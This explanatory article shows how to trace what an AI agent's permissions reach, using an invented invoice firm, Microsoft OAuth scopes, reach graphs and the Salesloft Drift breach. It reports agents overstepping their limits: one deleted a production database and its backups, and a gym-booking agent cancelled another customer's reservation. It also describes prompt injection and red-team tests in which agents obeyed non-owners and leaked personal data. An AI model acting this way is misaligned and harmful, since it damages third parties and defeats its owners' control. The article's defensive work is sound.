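# The blast radius of an AI agent's permissions: how to trace, record and update what a grant reaches

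## What an agent is given, and what "blast radius" means

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often without a person approving each step. To be useful in an office, it needs someone to give it access to mail, files or business software. The blast radius of an agent's permissions is everything that could be read, changed or harmed through them, directly or indirectly, if the agent makes a mistake, is misled or is taken over. It is often wider than the person who granted the permissions expected. For example, a permission to read mail may cover one mailbox or every mailbox in the company, and both versions can have the same name.

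An agent reaches another system, such as a mail, file or payment service, through a connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents discover and call the tools a connector's server offers. The number of these tools has grown fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share built to take actions.

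In an invented firm of 200 staff, the head of accounts payable, who runs the team that pays suppliers, has set up an invoice assistant. This agent picks up invoices from email, files them and prepares the payments.

| System | What the assistant may do | Why it needs this |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices mailbox | Read | Suppliers send their invoices there |
| Finance folder | Read and write | It files each invoice and compares it with earlier ones |
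| Accounting system | Create draft payments | A person releases each draft, and until then no money moves |

The assistant's mandate is the task and its limits. A grant is a permission exactly as the mail, file or accounting service enforces it. The table describes the grants as the head of accounts payable would, but the services may well allow more than the table describes.

### From the consent screen to the token

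Many office services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. The application sends the user to a sign-in page with a list of scopes, the named permissions it requests, such as "read mail". In Microsoft's version, the sign-in service checks for an earlier consent that covers the request. If it finds none, it shows a consent screen that lists the permissions and identifies the application's publisher. Once the user accepts, the sign-in service issues an access token, a string that the agent attaches to every request and the mail or file service checks before responding.

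Access tokens expire, so the application may also get a longer-lived refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens while the user is away. Microsoft's consent page lists this as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to" alongside any delegated permission. A user who accepts is usually authorising work that continues after they close the window.

Scope names need careful reading. Microsoft builds them from a resource, an operation and a constraint. Application.ReadWrite.All lets an app manage every application in the organisation, while Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy covers only those it created or owns. "ReadWrite" means read, create, update and delete. If the Finance folder is on a service that uses this convention, the assistant's permission to "read and write" also lets it delete, which the firm may not have intended.

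An agent that runs at night has no user to sign in as. It uses a service account, which belongs to a program (Microsoft calls it a service principal), and proves its identity with its own ID and a secret. Administrators can assign the account roles, which are named bundles of permissions, and these may never appear on a consent screen. The owner of a service can also preauthorise an application so that users see no prompt. An inventory that starts from consent screens will therefore miss some grants.

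Vendors have begun to limit what an agent's account can hold. Microsoft bars its dedicated agent identities from the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator. It describes the roles it does permit as lower-privileged, but they still include Exchange Administrator, which, according to Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, people need to assign mailbox permissions to applications.

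### The same permission with and without a user

A delegated permission lets an agent act for a particular user, but only within the limits of what that user may do. Microsoft gives the example of an application that has the delegated permission Files.Read.All for a user called Tom. Despite the "All", the application can read only the files that Tom can open, including those he created, those colleagues shared with him and those he can see as a member of a team or group. The application's reach therefore changes when Tom's access changes. If he joins a project team on Monday and gains access to its files, the application can read them that day too, without a new consent screen.

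An application permission belongs to the agent itself, so no signed-in user's access limits it. As an application permission, Files.Read.All lets the agent read every file in the organisation. Only an administrator can consent to it, which is some protection, but the administrator may not be the person who knows what the task requires.

Suppose the head of accounts payable asks for the assistant to have access to only the invoices mailbox, and an administrator gives it the application permission Mail.Read so that it can work overnight. By default that permission covers all mailboxes, so the assistant can now read the mail of 200 people, including the directors and the payroll clerk.

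Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, does allow an administrator to limit the permission to chosen mailboxes. But grants in Exchange add to those in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of accounts and permissions. Microsoft warns that adding a narrow Mail.Read in Exchange does not effectively limit access if the organisation-wide Mail.Read stays in place in Entra ID. The administrator has to remove the broad grant as well. While the broad grant remains, someone who checks only the Exchange setting would wrongly record that the agent can read only the chosen mailboxes.

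A delegated grant avoids this problem but can create another. If the head of accounts payable signs in and delegates file access to the assistant, the assistant may inherit access to everything that manager can open, not just the Finance folder. The same grant from a junior clerk would reach fewer files.

### How the term travelled

The term "blast radius" comes from explosives, where it means the distance from a blast within which things are damaged. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, a guide to replacing terms in software, recommends "extent" or "affected components" instead, partly because of the term's military origin and partly because translators may mistranslate it. People still use "blast radius".

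Cloud engineers adopted the term "blast radius" to talk about failures. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes its use at Amazon Web Services. In April 2011, a faulty network change there made 13 percent of the storage volumes in one zone unavailable, and the resulting load degraded a shared control system across the whole region. The engineers were already trying to make outages rare and short. Reducing the blast radius meant also limiting how many customers and resources each outage affected. They built their new database from many small, independent cells, each serving few clients, so that one cell could fail without taking the others down.

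*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines an agent's blast radius as whatever a single error or takeover can access or cause "before a new authorization decision is required". On this account, the radius depends on the agent's effective capabilities: its credentials and delegated tokens, the files and network routes open to it, its tools, and any other service willing to act on its behalf. A warning in the agent's instructions removes none of these. Jarmak's leading example is an operator's own report of an agent that deleted a production database and then the backups. The second deletion required no extra permission because one credential worked on both systems. A single self-reported incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how two systems that look separate on an architecture diagram can fall within the same blast radius.

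The last part of the definition sets where tracing stops. The invoice assistant's radius includes every draft payment it can create but not the bank, because a person must decide again before money moves. The reliability of that boundary depends on how carefully the person reviews each draft. Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex, and a clerk who releases forty drafts in a morning may be doing so. It is safer to mark the approval step on the map and keep tracing beyond it than to end the map there.

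### Entry points, likelihood and the number of permissions

Blast radius is different from attack surface, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Blast radius is how far the damage can go afterwards. The invoices mailbox is part of both, because anyone can send a message to it and the assistant can expose its contents. The accounting system may have very few openings to the outside and still be well within the blast radius.

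Likelihood is a further quantity. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) keeps it apart from reach in the mathematics. Each service v has a weight w(v), and the blast radius of a compromised point x is the sum of the weights of all the services reachable from x:

BR(x) = Σ w(v), over every service v reachable from x

Probability enters only at the next step, which multiplies BR(x) by p(x), the chance of a compromise at x, and sums the results over all points.

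Some invented figures for the invoice assistant show the difference. Suppose the invoices mailbox has a weight of 2, the Finance folder 5 and the draft payments 3, so the radius is 10. If the chance of a compromise in a year is 5 percent, the probability-weighted figure is 0.5. A more reliable model might halve that chance, which would lower the probability-weighted figure to 0.25 but leave the radius at 10. If the mail grant instead covered all the firm's mailboxes, with a combined weight of 40, the radius would rise to 48, even though the assistant would still hold three permissions and be no more likely to go wrong.

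Safety tests of agents mostly measure how likely agents are to behave unsafely. Jarmak cites a 2026 test by Zhou and colleagues, which ran 20 pairings of a model with its surrounding software through 328 tasks containing planted risks. Signs of unsafe behaviour that the testers had specified in advance appeared in 68.0 percent of the 6,560 runs. That rate is high for those tasks, but it doesn't estimate how often deployed agents fail or how much damage an unsafe run could do in a particular firm, which depends on the grants. The credential paper takes both likelihood and damage into account when it advises that points with a high probability of compromise should control little weight. An agent that regularly reads mail from strangers is one such point.

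Counting permissions is a poor substitute for either measure. Microsoft allows a business application to request up to 400, and most of a long list might be as modest as User.Read, which reads the signed-in user's own profile. Directory.AccessAsUser.All is a single entry and opens nearly all the operations in Entra ID. (Microsoft blocks it for agent identities.)

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

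The standard advice on how much access to give is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Jarmak adds a time limit, so that an agent holds a capability only while the current task needs it. Jarmak also recommends read-only access by default, with each write requiring a separate, short-lived permission for one named target.

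Permissions can also be too narrow. Jarmak reports one organisation's account of a year of internal deployments, in which agents with overly narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. Setting read and write access separately addresses both problems. The invoice assistant may need to read several years of invoices to spot a duplicate, but that does not require permission to delete them. Read access is still risky, because what an agent writes may disclose anything it can read.

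Least privilege limits how much authority an agent holds, but it doesn't determine whose purposes that authority serves. In the confused deputy problem, a program uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the case of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing records named their file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote them.

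Agents make this easier because the actor that picks an action, the user who asked for the work, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different, as Surapani and colleagues point out. The service can establish that a request comes from the invoice assistant, which is authentication. Authorization concerns whether the assistant should be making that request for this person and this task, and a valid token doesn't establish that. Say a supplier writes to the invoices mailbox that its bank details have changed and that all outstanding invoices should be paid to the new account. The supplier has no right to create payments in the firm's books, but the assistant does, and if it complies, the supplier has in effect used the assistant's right.

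### Mistakes, planted instructions and stolen credentials

An agent can cause harm through its own error, without any attack. For example, the assistant might misread a decimal point and draft a payment of £48,000 for a £4,800 invoice, or save a new file over last year's ledger.

It can also begin with text that somebody planted. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions inside material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or, in this case, a line of white type on an invoice. This is hard to prevent because language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. An agent must let what it reads affect what it does, so a text's influence on the agent doesn't show that the text is hostile. Jarmak considers filters useful but assumes that they will sometimes fail. Surapani and colleagues treat the attack as a way around authorization, a variant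 of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gets the agent to act with the human user's authority. On that view, the remedy has to include a check on each action when the agent attempts it, because a better-behaved model would still hold the same authority.

With an application permission, a thief who steals the assistant's ID and secret can sign in without the assistant and without a user present. The firm may have built the assistant so that its software opens only the invoices mailbox, and that restriction holds while the assistant is merely confused or misled. But a thief can bypass it by calling the mail service directly, and can then reach every mailbox if the grant covers them all. Measuring the agent's reach therefore has to start from what each service enforces, regardless of which tools the designer gave the agent.

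A more accurate model, better screening of incoming text and more careful storage of secrets each make a different one of these events less likely. A narrower grant limits the damage from any of them. The agent's direct reach is everything the grants open by themselves. If somebody saved a supplier portal's password in a spreadsheet in the Finance folder, the assistant also has indirect reach into that portal, which appears on none of its consent screens.

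## Tracing which systems a grant reaches

To find the supplier portal, someone has to look inside the Finance folder, notice the password and work out what it opens. Tracing makes that search systematic. The tracer lists every credential the agent can use, translates each scope into the operations the service actually allows, and lists the resources those operations apply to. The tracer then follows the indirect paths from each resource until a full pass finds nothing new.

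### Credentials, operations and resources

Tracing starts with the agent's credentials because a service responds to whoever presents a valid one, regardless of the mandate. The list should cover the agent's ID and secret, access and refresh tokens, API keys (long-lived strings that identify a program to a service) and any password in its settings or on the machine where it runs. Credentials that nobody uses any more belong on the list if they still work. The tracer should also note where copies of each credential are kept and who can revoke it, since a vendor that hosts the agent may hold a copy that the firm cannot see.

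The invoice assistant uses one ID and secret for mail and files, and an API key for the accounting system. The tracer also finds a refresh token from the first week, when the head of accounts payable tried the assistant under a personal login. An administrator revokes the token, because otherwise the map would have to include everything the head of accounts payable can open.

Next, the tracer replaces each scope name with the actions it allows. "Read and write" on the Finance folder becomes read, create, change and delete. Suppose the administrator has removed the organisation-wide Mail.Read and left access to only the invoices mailbox. The accounting key can create draft payments, but the administrator confirms that it cannot release them or edit supplier records. Sharing needs its own line because an agent that can share a folder can give other people access, which the word "write" doesn't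 make clear.

The list of resources should be as detailed as the permissions. "Accounting system" is too coarse for an agent that can create draft payments but can't edit the supplier list, so the two get separate entries. The tracer also has to look at what the resources contain, because a label like "finance documents" wouldn't show that one of the documents is a list of passwords.

### The map as a graph

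A reach map is a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Its nodes are the agent, the resources, and any other program that acts, such as a scheduled job. Five kinds of edge cover most of what a tracer will find in an office.

| Edge | Meaning | Example in the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | The first node can obtain the contents of the second | Assistant to invoices mailbox |
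| Can write | The first can create, change or delete things in the second | Assistant to Finance folder |
| Holds a credential for | The first contains a password, key or token that works on the second | Finance folder to supplier portal |
| Triggers | The first starts the second or supplies the data it acts on | Finance folder to nightly job |
| Can change permissions | The first can alter who may use the second | None for the assistant, unless it can share the folder |

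Whether the search can follow an edge depends on how the agent reached the node before it. Reading a folder is enough to pick up a password, but influencing a job that reads the folder takes write access. The search therefore has to keep track of pairs, such as (Finance folder, read) and (Finance folder, write). If R₀ is the set of pairs that the grants give directly, each round extends it:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus every pair that one usable edge connects to a pair in Rₖ

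The search stops when a round adds nothing, that is, when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. It must stop eventually, because n resources and m operations allow at most n × m pairs and every round except the last adds at least one. A map with 50 resources and four operations has at most 200 pairs.

Permission reviews most easily miss the path from an agent that writes to a resource to whatever reads that resource. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses this path to build a graph of agents, in which one agent can influence another if it can write to a resource that the other can read. The reader may also be a scheduled job or a person. The tracer therefore has to identify who or what reads each resource after the agent writes to it.

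### The search on the invoice assistant

The Finance folder contains the password to a portal where a large supplier's customers can view orders and download invoices. Every night, a job also copies a spreadsheet, including bank details, from the folder into the accounting system's supplier list.

| Round | Node examined | What the tracer finds | New on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The assistant | Grants for mail, files and drafts | Invoices mailbox, Finance folder, draft payments |
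| 1 | Invoices mailbox | No passwords, and no accounts that send password resets to this address | Nothing |
| 1 | Finance folder | A file with the portal's password | Supplier portal |
| 1 | Finance folder | A spreadsheet that the nightly job copies | Supplier list |
| 1 | Draft payments | A person must release each draft | Nothing without an approval |
| 2 | Supplier portal | Orders and invoices, with no further credentials or jobs | Nothing |
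| 2 | Supplier list | New drafts take their bank details from it, and drafts are already on the map | Nothing |

The assistant reaches five systems or functions, three of them directly. This count excludes the nightly job, which is only the route from the folder to the supplier list, and the bank, which stays on the map but is beyond the marked approval step.

The check for password resets is easy to forget. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, note that an agent with permission to read email could use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. If the portal account used the invoices address, the assistant could reset the password and reach the portal even after someone deleted the password file.

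The supplier list shows why the tracer has to look beyond the accounting system's own settings. The administrator was right that the assistant's key cannot edit supplier records, but the nightly job copies whatever is in the spreadsheet into those records under its own account. The assistant can therefore change a supplier's bank details by editing a cell before the job runs, and nobody has to approve the change. Control over both the bank details and the drafts is worse than control over either alone.

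The portal edge needs a note about who could use it. The assistant may have no tool for signing in to websites, but it could copy the password into a summary. A thief with the assistant's credentials could also read the file and sign in from anywhere.

If the assistant had read-only access to the Finance folder, it would still reach the portal but could no longer influence the supplier list, which would leave four nodes. The indirect nodes also add to the weighted radius. The three direct nodes had invented weights that added up to 10. If the portal has a weight of 4 and the supplier list 8, including both raises the radius to 22 without any new grants.

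### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 an intruder copied data from many companies through the connections of a single AI chatbot, Salesloft's Drift. Businesses used Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the intrusion to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. Between March and June 2025, the intruder downloaded material from that account, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), took the tokens for customers' integrations and used them to reach the customers' data. A summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, also reports that the intruder searched for secrets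 and stole some from configuration settings. That may be how the intruder got from the code to the cloud environment, but the summary doesn't state this explicitly.

The main account of the thefts, from Google's threat intelligence team, is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The tokens were valid, so the intruder didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Google judged that the main aim was to collect credentials.

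Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's first notice told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. On 28 August Google reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for a separate integration, Drift Email, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the stolen tokens worked on hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google's post does not include that list.

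The number of victims depends on what a source counts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A later article in The Hacker News (2025), from early September, reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* gives about 760 Salesforce instances and 1.5 billion records, but neither Google's report nor Salesloft's updates confirm those figures. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes 5 percent of the firm's 2025 investigations with a known entry route to breaches through a third party, and 32 percent to software exploits. The 5 percent figure doesn't measure how many organisations an attacker can reach with one stolen store of tokens.

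The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of what the intruder did in its Salesforce account. One second after signing in on 12 August, the intruder requested a list of every type of record there. Over the next days the intruder looked up the fields in a support case, counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked the limits on data requests. An owner tracing a grant should make much the same inventory before anything goes wrong. On 17 August the intruder ran an export job that copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job to hide it. Cloudflare says the intruder took only case text and contact details, not attachments. The earlier queries suggest that the token could reach more than the intruder exported.

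The next edge on this path was in the case text. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send secrets, but people with a technical problem sometimes paste keys or logs into a support request. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them. It saw no suspicious activity with any of them. The path from Drift's token to a Cloudflare customer's account therefore ran through a text field that would appear in a Salesforce permission only as case data. RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments* reports that Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks confirmed similar thefts of business contacts and support-case details.

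No one has proven that a credential from these thefts was used to enter another system. The strongest claim concerns Gainsight, a maker of customer-management software that was also a Drift customer. In November 2025 someone used tokens belonging to Gainsight's connector to reach its customers' Salesforce data, and CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach* reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected instances. According to TechRadar, a member of the group that claimed the Drift thefts said it had used secrets from Drift to get into Gainsight. Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* does not confirm this. The 285 tokens in the attackers' file were created between October 2017 and August 2023, and by late November 2025 only about 23 percent of them still existed in Gainsight's systems. This makes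 it less likely that the attackers copied them from those systems after the Drift breach. The investigators never identified the source. Some of the tokens still worked years after their creation, which is a good reason to include old tokens in the first step of a trace.

The security company Sophos had installed Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which it says significantly reduced the risk to its customer data (Sophos, 2025). It still replaced all the secrets related to Drift and checked the other services involved.

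During the clean-up, Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other software with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Larsen and colleagues also advise searching exposed data for the prefix "AKIA", which marks a long-term AWS key, for addresses containing "snowflakecomputing.com", and for words such as "password", "secret" and "key". The invoice firm can run the same search on the Finance folder and the invoices mailbox. It would probably find the portal password, unless the column containing it has a less obvious name.

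### Why no general procedure can be complete

The search on the invoice assistant ended because its map had a fixed set of nodes and edges. In an office, people create accounts, share folders and give others access, and each change can make others possible. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether a procedure could predict everything these changes could lead to.

They modelled permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists the rights the row has over the column. Commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, rows or columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give anyone read access. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can add it to a cell that did not have it before.

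Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses the commands to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The table serves as the machine's memory, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing had shown that no procedure can predict, for every machine, whether it will reach that state.

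The proof relies on a table that can grow without limit. If nobody can add rows or columns, the table has a finite number of possible states, and a computer could in principle check them all. But even ten users, 20 resources and four rights allow 2⁸⁰⁰ different tables. The reach search avoids checking every table because it never removes a pair once it has added it, so it handles each pair only once.

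The theorem rules out a product that finds every possible leak in every permission system, but not a correct answer for one firm with known rules. Nor does it excuse missing the nightly job, which the tracer could have found by asking the accounting team. The theorem matters most when an agent can change permissions, create accounts or set up new jobs, because these actions can add edges to the map. A cautious tracer treats such an agent as already reaching everything it could give itself access to. This may overstate the agent's reach, but it lets the search finish.

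The problem becomes much easier when the rules are limited. The take-grant model, which is also a graph, has only four rules. A node with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds. A node with the "grant" right over another can pass on its own rights to the other. Nodes can also create new nodes and give up rights. In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed that a computer can decide whether one node could ever acquire a given right over another in time proportional to the number of nodes and edges in the graph.

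Some office permissions fit this model well. Being able to read the portal's password is like having a take right over the portal account, since anyone with the password can do everything the account can. Sharing a folder is like a grant. But real services also have approvals, time limits and conditions that the four rules leave out. The fast answer also assumes that everyone who could pass on a right will cooperate, so it describes the worst case.

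If they tracked only rights, neither model would flag the assistant's path to the supplier list, because the assistant never acquires permission to edit that list. It changes a spreadsheet, and the job then uses its own permission to edit the list. An analysis of leaking rights could correctly find no leak even though a supplier's bank details changed overnight. The reach map therefore needs the "triggers" edge as well as edges for permissions and passwords.

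Shi and colleagues prove a different limit, on predicting the agent's behaviour. An agent could be told to simulate a computer program and to delete the system's files only if the program finishes. A checker that could tell whether every such agent was safe could also tell whether every program finishes, which is impossible. Their conclusion that this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible" doesn't hold for blast radius, because a reach map covers every operation the service allows, whatever the agent would choose to do.

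### When a map overstates or understates reach

A map overstates reach when it includes an edge that nothing can use. For example, the portal password may have expired, or the nightly job may reject changed bank details until someone confirms them. Parisel contrasts graphs built from permissions alone with attack graphs, an older kind of security map in which each edge is labelled with the conditions that make the step possible. A permissions graph shows only potential risk until someone links each edge to a workflow that could really happen. The tracer can write the condition beside the edge, such as "works if the password is current", and remove the edge only after checking.

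Coarse nodes can make a map overstate or understate a grant's reach. In the Drift Email thefts, the intruder could reach only the Workspace accounts that their owners had connected to Drift, so a map with one node for a company's whole Workspace would have overstated the reach. If the invoice firm used a single node for the accounting system, the search would understate it. The search would mark the system as reached in the first step because of the drafts, find nothing new at the nightly job, and stop with four nodes. It would miss the supplier list, which is probably the most dangerous of the five.

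Cut-off scores can also hide paths. Parisel includes an edge between two agents only if its score reaches a threshold that the security team chooses. The score is higher when the agents' resources are further apart in the organisation. It equals 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources, multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Resources whose only shared unit is the whole firm (D = 0) score at least 0.5, while two resources within the finance department, one level down, score at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore exclude the link between the assistant and the nightly job, even if the job counted as an agent. Parisel leaves such local links to local controls, which makes sense when screening many agents for the worst combinations, but a map of one agent's reach should include them.

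Most understatements of a grant's reach have a simpler cause, which is that nobody looked or nobody told the tracer. Salesloft's first notice covered only Salesforce connections, and the known reach widened eight days later, when Google found the stolen email tokens. An empty row in the search table may mean that no edge exists or that nobody has checked, and the map should record which. For the invoices mailbox, a later reader can verify "no passwords found in a search of all messages on 3 March" but not "none".

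## Finding which people and roles a grant touches

The search on the invoice assistant found five systems or functions and no people. A mailbox counts as one entry no matter how many people's mail it holds. The search also follows edges outwards from the agent, so it doesn't show who can supply text that the assistant reads, or who reads what it writes. Some people the grant affects, such as the owner of a small supplier waiting for the firm to pay, have no account on any of the five.

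A tracer can find most of these people by listing four groups separately.

| Group | How to list them | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People whose information it can read | Open everything it can read and count the people who appear there | 1,400 supplier contacts in the mailbox and 200 staff in a payroll file in the Finance folder |
| People its actions affect | For everything it can create, change or delete, ask who relies on it | Suppliers awaiting payment, and the 200 staff if the firm pays wages from that file |
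| People who can give it instructions | For everything it reads, list who can write there, then add anyone who can address it directly | The head of accounts payable, the 12 staff who can edit the folder, and anyone outside who can send an email |
| People who can see what it produces | For everything it writes, list who can read there, then add anyone who receives it later | Everyone who can open the folder or see draft payments, and suppliers once a payment goes out |

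Research on assistants has concentrated on people who deal with them directly. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and describes a "single-user assumption", under which the software organises information and authority around one person even when its work involves others. The review records 123 roles for those other people. In 100 of them, the person used the assistant, received its messages or shared its infrastructure. Only eight were roles for people whose information turned up in the user's mail, messages or files. These figures count what researchers have studied. At the invoice firm the proportions are reversed, because almost none of the people the assistant can read about have ever used it.

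### Counting the people in the example

The mailbox and the payroll file together hold information about 1,600 people, or fewer if anyone appears in both, such as an employee whose own company supplies the firm.

The tracer should note how they got the figure of 1,400. Counting sender addresses is quick, but several people may share an address like "accounts@", and one person may use two. The count also misses people who are mentioned in the mail but never wrote. If a supplier explains a late invoice by saying its bookkeeper is in hospital, the mailbox holds health information about the bookkeeper. The tracer can record "1,400 contacts, by sender address" and add that the mail also mentions an unknown number of other people.

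The payroll file is in the folder, but the assistant doesn't need it to process invoices. The assistant could also change or delete the file, which could affect people's wages if the payroll run uses this copy. The tracer has to ask the payroll clerk whether it does.

The people who can give the assistant instructions are better recorded as "12 staff with edit access, plus anyone who can send email" than as a total. Counting the insiders gives about 12, but that figure would be misleading because anyone outside the firm can write to the mailbox, so the group has no upper limit. The 12 may not include everyone who can see the assistant's output, because other staff may have permission to open the folder without editing it.

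A payment usually carries a short reference that the recipient can read, so the assistant could pass information outside the firm even though it can't send email. A planted instruction could get it to put someone's salary in that field, and the clerk releasing the draft payment might mistake the figure for an invoice number.

### Instructions from people without authority

An agent may obey someone who has no authority over it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents with email accounts, file storage and a chat server, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher told Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, that time was running out and asked for a list of all emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the text of nine unrelated emails.

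In another test, the team planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in an owner's mail. The agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything unredacted, including the number.

The study shows why a tracer listing who can give an agent instructions should start with everyone who can reach it. The tracer can then mark which of them have authority. The study doesn't show how often such failures would happen in an office, because the team was looking for failures and had placed few restrictions on the agents.

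### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant found a way around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent told him it had tried this on the person in first place, "and it actually went through". Andrew moved from fourth to third, and when he asked the agent to put the other customer back, it could not.

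Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user cancelling another's reservation. Andrew wanted help with his own bookings, but that flaw let the agent affect other customers too. The person who lost a place had no dealings with the agent and no chance to refuse what it did.

The story has some weaknesses as evidence. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age notes considerable public scepticism about his account. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, published advice the next day, but ASD (2026) bases its description on the ABC report. Still, what Andrew describes could happen through an ordinary flaw, where software checks whether a user has signed in but not whether the booking belongs to that user.

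Before connecting an agent, a customer can easily ask who else uses the same queue, calendar or stock, and list them among the people the agent's actions could affect. The customer can't be expected to find flaws in a gym's software. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve other users or outside services. Under that recommendation, Andrew would have received a prompt before the agent acted on anyone else's booking.

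### How an agent acquires roles

An agent that acts for a user works within that user's roles, such as "accounts clerk". An agent with its own account has the roles an administrator assigns to that account, plus any access it gets from the account's groups. If an administrator adds the agent to the Finance group so that it can open a folder, the agent can also open anything else the group can, such as budget forecasts and the board's papers.

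To list an agent's roles, the tracer starts with each account the agent uses and follows its groups, including groups inside other groups. The tracer then translates each role into duties, such as "enter an invoice" or "change a supplier's bank details". Role names are a poor guide because two systems may use "editor" for different powers.

### When a shared agent lends out its role

A shared agent serves several people through one account. Suppose the firm lets all its staff ask the invoice assistant when a supplier will be paid. A purchasing clerk who cannot open the Finance folder could ask the assistant what the sales director earns. The file service would allow the request because the assistant's account has permission to read the payroll file. Its log would name the assistant, not the clerk.

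If U is the set of things the clerk may see and A the set the assistant may see, the clerk can now potentially obtain

U ∪ A,

which is everything either of them may see. A system that respected the clerk's role would limit the assistant's answers to

U ∩ A,

which is what both may see. The difference matters even if the assistant never makes a mistake, since answering questions from the files it can open is what it is for.

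An article that Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News describes the same problem at a marketing company. A new employee with deliberately limited access asks a shared agent to analyse why customers leave, and the agent replies with sensitive details about specific customers. The article doesn't name the marketing company or give evidence that the case happened, and Wing sells software that detects such gaps. But any agent that uses its own account and doesn't check who is asking can expose data that the user isn't allowed to see.

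The firm could have the assistant use each requester's delegated permission, so that the file service applies the clerk's limits. It could also run a separate agent for general questions, with access only to payment dates. Telling the assistant not to discuss salaries is weaker protection, as the Social Security number test suggests. Until the firm makes one of these changes, the tracer should list all 200 staff as people who can see the assistant's output, not just those with access to the folder, because anyone on staff can ask it a question.

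### Servers that do not tell callers apart

A connector can pass on authority in the same way. An MCP server often holds the credentials for the service behind it, and that service receives only the server's identity. If the server doesn't check who is calling, another agent or program can use its access. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. They describe servers for the chat service Slack that sign in once with a powerful token and use it for every request. Anyone who can call such a server can read or post messages without stealing the token.

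Huang and colleagues built a tool that follows the code from each incoming request to the sensitive operation it triggers and looks for an authorization check along the way. Where the code was unclear, they ran the server and tried the request. They classed 2,846 of 6,137 server projects (46.4 percent) as insecure.

That percentage includes servers with no authorization at all, which let everyone in, so it doesn't count only servers that confuse one caller with another. The paper lists 1,279 servers with no authorization, 242 that check once and store the result, and 1,639 whose checks while running are partial or depend on the server's saved state. These add up to more than 2,846, so some servers must fall into more than one category. The remaining 53.6 percent are not all safe. The paper lists only 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group.

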